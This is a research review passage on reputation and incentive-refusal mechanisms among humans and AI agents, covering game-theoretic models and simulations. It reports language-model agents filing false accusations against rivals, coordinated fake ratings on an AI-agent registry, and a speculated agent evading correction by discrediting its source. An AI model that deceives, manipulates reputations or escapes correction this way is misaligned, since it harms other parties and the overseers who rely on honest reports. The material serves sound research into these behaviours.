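The paper states that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed norms, but its figures show simple standing ahead of LR2 in the two hardest games. Stern judging failed completely, despite its success in evolutionary models. One possible reason is that an agent here makes a single move against all four neighbours at once. If some neighbours are in good standing and others aren't, any move earns the agent a bad reputation under stern judging. Letting agents decide separately whether to refuse each giver's incentives would avoid this problem.

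### People and programs in Cleanup

The studies so far used very simple games. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and learning agents in Cleanup, a more complex game in which somebody has to stop collecting apples to clean the river.

The 120 participants played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and their bars were missing. The researchers paid participants according to how many apples they collected.

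Groups cleaned and earned significantly more when players were identifiable (F(1, 310) = 199.4 for cleaning and 89.4 for the group's total score, both p < 0.0001). They also took turns at the river more often, and groups that took turns more earned more.

The researchers then trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five. Agents don't ordinarily care about their reputation, so the researchers added a penalty to their reward. It compared how much an agent had recently cleaned with the group average. An agent below the average lost about 2.7 for each unit of the shortfall, while an agent above it lost about 0.18 for each unit of the excess. The penalty for falling behind the group was therefore about 15 times the penalty for being ahead by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the agents' information about each other's cleaning.

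The agents showed the same pattern as the people. When identifiable, they cleaned more (F(1, 311) = 1090.7), earned more (F = 2030.3) and took turns more often (F = 758.3). The match in turn-taking is more informative than the match in cleaning, because the penalty does not require agents to take turns. The difference in cleaning follows more directly from the design, since the noise disrupts the comparison on which the penalty depends.

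Reputation is a less certain explanation for the people's behaviour. The identifiable condition changed both who could be recognised and whether contributions were visible. Players could also fine each other, which may have worked better when they could tell who wasn't cleaning. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had attributed the same data to a motivation for reputation. Hughes and colleagues say more cautiously that other mechanisms might produce the same results.

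The study is mainly evidence that agents need to know who did what in order to refuse rewards based on reputation. It didn't test this kind of refusal directly, because players could stop cleaning but couldn't pay each other or refuse payments.

### Why larger rewards can reduce trust

Rewarding good conduct can also backfire, even when nobody refuses the reward. In *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 90,000 players on a grid, half of them investors and half trustees. Each player dealt with four neighbours in the other role.

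An investor can keep 1 unit or invest it. Investing gives the trustee 3 units, and the trustee either returns a fixed fraction or keeps everything. An investor can also pay an extra 0.1 to offer a reward, which the trustee gets only if it returns the money. Players learn by copying others in the same role, not by reinforcement, and are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs.

When trustees who returned money gave back 60%, trust was highest at a reward of 2, which every investor offered. At a reward of 6, everyone still invested, but only about 63% of trustees returned any money. At larger rewards, some investors stopped investing.

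The cause is free-riding among the investors. An investor that offers no reward saves 0.1 but still gets its money back from trustees that other investors reward. Such investors therefore spread and replace those who offer rewards. Once too few rewards are left, trustees keep the money, and investing is no longer profitable.

The payoffs show why a larger reward makes this worse. A trustee gives up 1.8 per deal by returning the money. If all four neighbours invest, returning is the better choice only if the average reward across the four deals exceeds 1.8:

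| Reward | Neighbours who must offer it | Neighbours who can free-ride |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |

A small reward of 2 works because every investor has to contribute. If one stops paying, its trustees soon stop returning its money. With a reward of 10, three of the four neighbours can leave the payment to the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues also found that if trustees returned half the money, universal rewarding appeared only when offering a reward cost nearly as much as an investor could afford.

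The model includes incentives but neither reputation nor refusal, since trustees always receive the rewards they earn. The size of a reward is also independent of its cost, so an investor can pay 0.1 to give the trustee 10. This would be impossible if givers funded incentives from their own reward. The free-riding problem could still arise wherever several givers benefit from the same recipient's work, as in Cleanup.

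### How an honest party's reputation can destroy trade

In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) constructed a case in which a concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade, although economists usually expect such a concern to improve conduct.

A series of motorists each visit a mechanic once and decide whether to hire them. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the motorist wants, while a bad one replaces the engine every time. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic did, but not whether the cars needed them.

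Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and an honest mechanic, the wrong repair costs each of them 2, and not hiring gives both 0. Suppose also that the mechanic is bad with a probability of only 1%. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes, sets out the argument, which runs as follows with these numbers:

1. A bad mechanic is twice as likely as an honest one to replace any given engine. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad, while a single tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest.
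2. After seven engine replacements and no tune-ups, the probability of a bad mechanic is 56%. After eight it is 72%, and motorists stop hiring, because they do so only up to 67%.
3. An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row therefore can't afford an eighth. If the next car needs a new engine, the mechanic does a tune-up anyway. This costs 2 once, but it proves honesty and saves the business. It is worthwhile if the mechanic's discount factor is above 0.75.
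4. The eighth motorist foresees this. An honest mechanic would do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one would replace the engine whatever it needs. Either way the repair is wrong half the time, which is worth −0.5 on average, so the motorist doesn't hire.
5. Seven replacements are now enough to end the business, so the mechanic faces the same temptation after six. The seventh motorist foresees that and stays away as well. The argument repeats back to the first motorist, and nobody ever hires the mechanic.

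If an honest mechanic could commit to doing the right repair every time, the business would survive unless the first eight cars all needed new engines, a chance of 1 in 256. Without that commitment, motorists stay away because the mechanic would do a wrong repair to look honest.

This version of the argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, they may sometimes hire a mechanic, but an honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

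Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, work out which other games have this problem. Besides a patient long-term player and partners who each play once, it requires that:

- partners can decline to take part, which also hides what the long-term player would have done
- any conduct that attracts partners sometimes produces a record that looks bad
- the long-term player can avoid such a record by doing something that partners don't want
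- having no partners is the worst outcome for the long-term player
- few players are committed to good conduct regardless of their reputation.

With the numbers above, the last condition fails if more than a third of mechanics would always do the right repair, because motorists would then hire a mechanic with no record. Telling later motorists how well past repairs worked solves the problem only if this information is perfectly accurate.

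Limiting the record doesn't help much either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* considers motorists who see only recent repairs. The market still breaks down if they see many repairs. If they see only a few, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so reputation has no effect.

The problem can disappear if partners also have long-term interests, as Ely and Välimäki show, or if they can see the long-term player's actions directly. But *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when conduct affects the chance that a relationship ends for good, reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose every action is visible.

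Ely and colleagues let the mechanic give the motorist money along with the repair. A large enough gift can also rescue the market, but a smaller one makes no difference. In the example, a gift of more than 0.5 would make hiring worthwhile even if the mechanic did a tune-up every time. The bad mechanic in the model never gives anything, so a gift immediately shows that the mechanic is honest.

The motorists refuse to deal with the mechanic rather than refusing an incentive, but a similar problem could affect recipients that judge givers by their records. Suppose a giver in Cleanup can see how dirty the river is and the recipient can't. An honest giver pays for cleaning when the river needs it and for picking apples otherwise, while an exploitative giver always pays for cleaning. If recipients count each payment for cleaning against the giver, an honest giver might pay for picking apples even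 when the river is dirty, to protect its record. Recipients would then have reason to refuse the honest giver's incentives too.

A record of kept promises, which the recipient can check directly, avoids this problem. The risk is greater when recipients try to infer whether a giver's incentives were good for them, and when each recipient deals with the giver only once and so has no reason to take a chance on that giver.

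## How can givers manipulate their reputation, and what limits them?

A giver can manipulate its reputation by keeping only its small promises, by breaking promises only as often as recipients will tolerate, by returning under a new identity, or by spreading false reports about its rivals. Recipients can counter each tactic, but doing so also burdens honest givers, especially newcomers. The evidence below comes from economic models, simulated groups of AI agents, a public registry that rates AI agents, and online communities. None of it comes from agents that refuse incentives.

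### When honesty pays

Suppose the giver in Escape Room gets $D$ at the door and promises the recipient $x$ for pulling the lever. If the giver breaks its promise once, the recipient never pulls the lever for it again. Let δ be the giver's discount factor. Keeping every promise is then worth $(D-x)/(1-\delta)$, while a breach brings $D$ once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

$$\frac{D-x}{1-\delta} \ge D, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{x}{D}$$

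With a fair payment of 1, an honest giver in the original game gets 9 each round, while a giver that breaches gets 10 once. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as a breach when the discount factor is 0.1 or more. In the version where the door gives 1.1, honesty yields 0.1 each round and a breach yields 1.1 once, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.91. If the discount factor is the chance of another round, the giver must expect at least about 11 rounds in total.

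A larger payment lowers the trust score that the recipient requires but increases the giver's gain from a breach. In the 1.1 game, a payment of 1.05 splits the gain equally between the two, and the giver then needs a discount factor of 0.955.

Few scores react as fast as this condition assumes. If the giver can leave $n$ rounds unpaid before the recipient starts refusing, those rounds are worth $D(1-\delta^n)/(1-\delta)$, and honesty pays only if $\delta^n \ge x/D$. Take a giver in the original game that promises 2 and has kept 25 promises so far:

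| How the recipient treats breaches | Unpaid rounds before it refuses | Discount factor at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| One breach ends all dealings | 1 | 0.20 |
| Trust score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 | 7 | 0.79 |
| Trust score without forgetting | 26 | 0.94 |

A lasting habit has the same effect as a reputation score that updates slowly. If the recipient keeps pulling the lever for a few rounds after it has stopped trusting the giver, the giver benefits from those rounds without giving a reward.

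The condition also requires a giver that plans ahead. LIO givers look only one learning update ahead, so a refusal that starts later can't deter them. Givers that plan further ahead may look for ways around the score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the standard attacks on reputation systems and assumes that an attacker knows the system's rules. That assumption is sensible here because a giver can learn a recipient's threshold by watching which offers it accepts.

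### Earning trust on small stakes

The trust formula counts every kept promise equally, so a giver can build a good record by keeping small promises and then break a large one. Chelărescu raises this danger for agents that choose their partners, because a hostile agent could pretend to cooperate and do more damage once the other agent trusts it.

Suppose a giver first offers 0.2 for small tasks that cost the recipient 0.1 each. The recipient accepts these offers even though the giver is a stranger. After nine kept promises, the giver has paid out 1.8 and has a score of 10/11. It then promises 11 for a task that costs 10, which is just enough for the recipient to accept, and pays nothing. The recipient has gained 0.9 from the small tasks and loses 10 on the large one.

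A recipient can keep a giver from earning trust on small tasks and then cheating on a large one by weighting each deal by how much the recipient could lose. Each small task then counts a hundredth as much as the large one, so nine of them raise the giver's score only from 0.5 to 0.52. But an honest giver that can offer only small tasks at first would need 900 of them to qualify for the large one.

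Even a record earned on large deals may not be enough, because a good reputation can make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents sell services, and a better, longer record brings an agent more business. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly and earn a fee $f$ per unit of business, or take a share θ of everything its customers have entrusted to it and start again with a poor record.

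If reputations change slowly, a unit of business is worth $f/(1-\delta)$ to an agent that stays honest forever, and θ to one that cheats now. When θ is larger, every additional unit of business increases the temptation. Under the paper's main settings, the fee is 0.06, the agent can take 0.7, and starting again costs 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent compares these totals:

| Business, as a share of the maximum | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
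|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

An agent cheats only if it has more than about 45% of the maximum business. But with a discount factor of 0.95, future fees are worth more than the agent could take by cheating, and its temptation to cheat falls as its business grows.

A recipient could respond by capping the size of each deal, so that a giver would always lose more from future refusals than it could gain from a breach. But the recipient would then also have to turn down large offers from honest givers.

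### Mixing good and bad conduct

A recipient that accepts every offer above a threshold gives the giver no reason to keep all its promises. In the original Escape Room, a payment of 2 requires a score of one half. A giver that alternates between keeping and breaking its promises, starting with a kept one, never falls below that score. It earns an average of 9 a round, compared with 8 if it always pays. Alternating remains the better choice however patient the giver is, because the recipient never starts refusing.

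In this case the recipient receives 2 half the time and loses 1 every time, so it breaks even and gets none of the gain. In general, a giver whose score stays exactly at the threshold gives rewards that equal the recipient's opportunity cost on average. Pooled records are riskier, because a giver could reliably reward most recipients and use the resulting score to cheat another in every deal.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) examines a similar tactic, false reporting, among language-model agents. The agents compete in three simulated settings: promoting products on social media, running rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents are bad actors. Any agent can report another for breaking the rules, and the reported agent may be removed, so bad actors can gain by lying. The study scores how reliable each agent's reports are. It doesn't score givers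 or promises, so applying its results to givers is an inference.

The simplest version scores an agent with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports as

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new agent starts with a reputation score of 2/3. The system checks an accusation once the combined scores of the agents reporting it reach 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone. An agent that files one valid report for every two false ones settles at a score of 1/3, and its reports continue to count indefinitely at half the weight of a new agent's. To stay above 2/3, an agent has to keep false reports below a third of its total.

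Ye and Steinhardt then make each false report count three times as much as a valid one. An agent whose reports are half valid and half false settles at 0.25 under this rule, compared with 0.5 before. But it stays there however long it continues, so they also make the penalty grow: the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9. No steady mix can then preserve a score. The last column gives the most false reports an agent can fit into 300 reports without falling below 2/3, which follows from the study's formulas:

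| Weight of a false report | Long-run score if half the reports are false | Share of false reports that keeps the score above 2/3 | False reports possible in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | under 1/3 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.25 | under 1/7 | 42 |
| 3, 6, 9 and so on | 0 | none | 9 |

They tested five mechanisms against four kinds of bad actor in each setting, which makes 12 combinations. Accuracy measures how well a mechanism removed rule-breakers while sparing the other agents, with 1 equal to random removal. Cost is the computation spent on checking reports, compared with checking every one:

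| Mechanism | Accuracy, lowest to highest | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 0.74–3.14 | none |
| Check every report | 0.92–5.07 | 1 |
| Check reports and remove false reporters | 0.72–6.83 | 0.14–1.97 |
| Score with equal weights | 1.25–7.65 | 0.64–1.85 |
| Score with growing penalties | 1.77–4.47 | 0.63–1.71 |

Ye and Steinhardt prefer the growing penalties as the most dependable mechanism. They came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them cost less than checking every report. Removing false reporters worked best against agents instructed to abuse the system, but it also punished honest agents for occasional mistakes, and in one combination it did worse than random removal.

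The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so they hardly test the long-run behaviour that the argument for growing penalties depends on. The formulas also assume that an agent keeps to a fixed mix of true and false reports, but an agent that watches its score could file false reports only when its score is high enough to absorb the penalty.

Growing penalties would eventually shut out honest but imperfect givers. Suppose a recipient adds these penalties to the default trust formula and requires a score of one half. A giver that keeps 90% of its promises falls below this threshold after about 60 deals, although its offers of 2 are worth an average of 0.8 each to the recipient. A giver that keeps 99% lasts about 6,600 deals. The recipient could reduce this problem by letting a giver make up a missed payment or by forgetting old breaches, but forgetting also lets a dishonest giver regain trust.

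### Returning under a new name

Whitewashing means dropping a bad record by returning under a new identity. In the original Escape Room, where the recipient accepts a stranger's offer of 2, a giver can promise 2, give nothing, and come back under another name. This giver gets 10 every round, while an honest one gets 8. The recipient loses 1 each time, and its rule of refusing anyone who has cheated it doesn't help because it doesn't recognize the giver under a new name.

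Recipients can protect themselves by distrusting strangers, but this harms honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001) prove in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this harm is unavoidable in a large population where new names are free. Their players meet in random pairs for a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

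If players can't change their names, they can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. If they can, a player can cheat, gain 1, and return as a newcomer. A new name must therefore cost at least 1. Friedman and Resnick describe a convention that achieves this, which they call paying your dues:

1. A newcomer cooperates with an established player.
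2. The established player sometimes defects, so the newcomer gets −1 instead of 1.
3. If players stay for a long time, the established player needs to defect only about half the time. The newcomer then loses 1 on average, which cancels the gain from cheating.

The established player gains only half of what the newcomer loses, so the group loses about 0.5 per newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do noticeably better if players sometimes make mistakes. Under a more generous convention, players trust every newcomer until somebody defects, and then everybody defects forever. Cooperation collapses at once in a large population, because somebody defects by mistake in almost every round. Letting newcomers start with low stakes is less efficient than dues, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

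A giver without a reputation must deliver its dues, an unusually large reward, before the recipient acts. If it only promises the reward, it can break the promise and change its name again. Friedman and Resnick mention people who traded playing cards online and required the trader without a reputation to send their card first.

An entry fee also makes a new name expensive, but one fee rarely suits everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and wealthy players value money a hundredth as much as poor players do. The fee would have to be around 100 to offset the gain of 1 that a wealthy player gets from cheating. A poor player can earn only about 10 in total, so the fee would keep poor players out.

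Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies an identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Players can stay anonymous but can't escape their records, and they defect against anyone without a certified identifier. For learning agents, the intermediary would have to issue identifiers to their operators, because one operator can run any number of agents.

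Identity requirements can also drive away good participants. Hill and Shaw, in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that began requiring contributors to have accounts. Low-quality contributions fell, but high-quality contributions fell by much more. Even people who already had accounts contributed less, apparently because edits by people without accounts had prompted some of their work. Givers in a market for incentives may respond differently, since they expect to profit from taking part.

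### What a financial stake adds

In Gatta and colleagues' model, reputation isn't enough to keep an agent honest if the agent can gain more by cheating than its future fees are worth and then cheaply start again under a new identity. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent if the new identity regains business quickly. Cheating is even more attractive if the agent can keep part of its old record, so a system that forgives serious misconduct gives its best-rated members more reason to commit it.

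One remedy is a deposit, called a stake, that grows with the agent's business and that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In the example above, where the largest agents cheated, suppose each agent must deposit 10% of its business and loses 0.03 in other income per unit deposited. Staying honest is then worth 0.57 to the largest agent and cheating about 0.56, so even this agent stays honest. The deposit costs honest agents 5% of their fees.

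Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents never improve their service when the stake rises, and may put in less effort, because each customer brings them less profit. If deposits are very expensive to maintain, a higher stake can even make cheating more tempting for some agents, though under the model's assumptions it doesn't make an honest agent cheat when reputations change slowly. The model also assumes that misconduct always damages the agent's record, and it leaves out false ratings.

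A stake has a simple effect on the giver's honesty condition. If the giver forfeits $s$ when it breaks a promise, a breach brings $D-s$, and honesty pays if

$$\delta \ge \frac{x-s}{D-s}$$

In the 1.1 game with a payment of 1, a stake of 0.9 lowers the required discount factor from 0.91 to 0.5. A stake equal to the whole payment lowers it to zero, so the recipient doesn't need to know anything about the giver's past. But somebody has to hold the stake and decide whether the giver broke its promise. If the recipient decides, it can claim the stake dishonestly.

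### False reports about rivals

When recipients share their records, a giver can damage a competitor by getting others to make false reports of broken promises. A recipient with a higher threshold will refuse a giver after fewer false reports. In the game with a payment of 1.1, a giver that has kept nine promises is just acceptable. One false report lowers its score from 0.91 to 0.83, and it must then keep ten more promises to recover. In the original game, with a payment of 2, shutting out the same giver would take ten false reports.

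Ye and Steinhardt trained some agents on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to their simulations. Although not trained to file false reports, these agents filed many against competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings. When every report led to removal, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing a competitor that overfished also protected their own catch.

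False reports are also cheap in practice. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a registry on three blockchains where AI agents can look up each other's ratings. The data run from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May. An agent's owner can't rate it from the registered account, but anyone else can, without showing that they have ever dealt with it:

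| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. Shared funding suggests that the same party controlled the accounts, but it doesn't prove this or show that the ratings were dishonest.

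The registry reports a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single extreme rating can move any agent's average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to the range 0 to 100 wouldn't solve the problem, because the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to pass 90.

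Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, which an attacker can control only by supplying about half the ratings. They also recommend giving more weight to reviewers with evidence of a real deal and limiting each reviewer's influence, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Such a limit achieves little if new accounts are almost free, so protection against false reports depends partly on protection against whitewashing. Strict filtering would also erase the entire record of most agents on two of the three chains.

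Jurca and Faltings's fine for contradicting the provider won't stop a client that is determined to do harm. But in their model, the provider can identify such a client from its first false complaint, because honest clients never complain about good service. The provider can then stop making an effort for that client and return its money. This limits each malicious client to one false report, provided that it can't easily change its identity.

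If honest clients sometimes complain by mistake, a malicious client can pass as honest by making false complaints at the same rate. In Jurca and Faltings's pizza service example, the provider earns an average of 0.19 per order and loses 2.5 for each negative report, so it keeps serving a client as long as the client complains falsely about no more than roughly 7.6% of orders.

### Can a recipient misuse refusal?

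An agent that can refuse to deal with others can also threaten to do so. Jurca and Faltings describe a provider that delivers late on purpose and refuses future orders from anyone who complains. In their example, a pizza costs 1 delivered or 1.2 at a restaurant, and a warm one is worth 2 to the client. Clients save 0.2 by ordering in, so they tolerate losing the full value of 2 on up to a tenth of their orders. Up to 10% of the recorded reports could therefore be false praise.

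Clients can limit this by continuing to complain. If the provider believes that 40% of clients always report the truth, it deliberately delivers late at most once to a client that complains. If it believes that only 20% do, it may deliver late up to three times before it stops.

A recipient could similarly threaten to give an honest giver a bad rating unless the giver offers more. Ye and Steinhardt's results make this plausible, since their agents made false accusations when they stood to gain from removing a rival. But those agents were reporting competitors, not refusing rewards.

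A recipient might also call a source untrustworthy to escape correction it deserves. No published experiment appears to have tested this. The closest evidence is the LR2 experiment, where cooperation fell sharply once some agents ignored their neighbours' assessments. But the researchers had built those agents to ignore them, so it is still unknown whether a learning agent would choose to escape correction.
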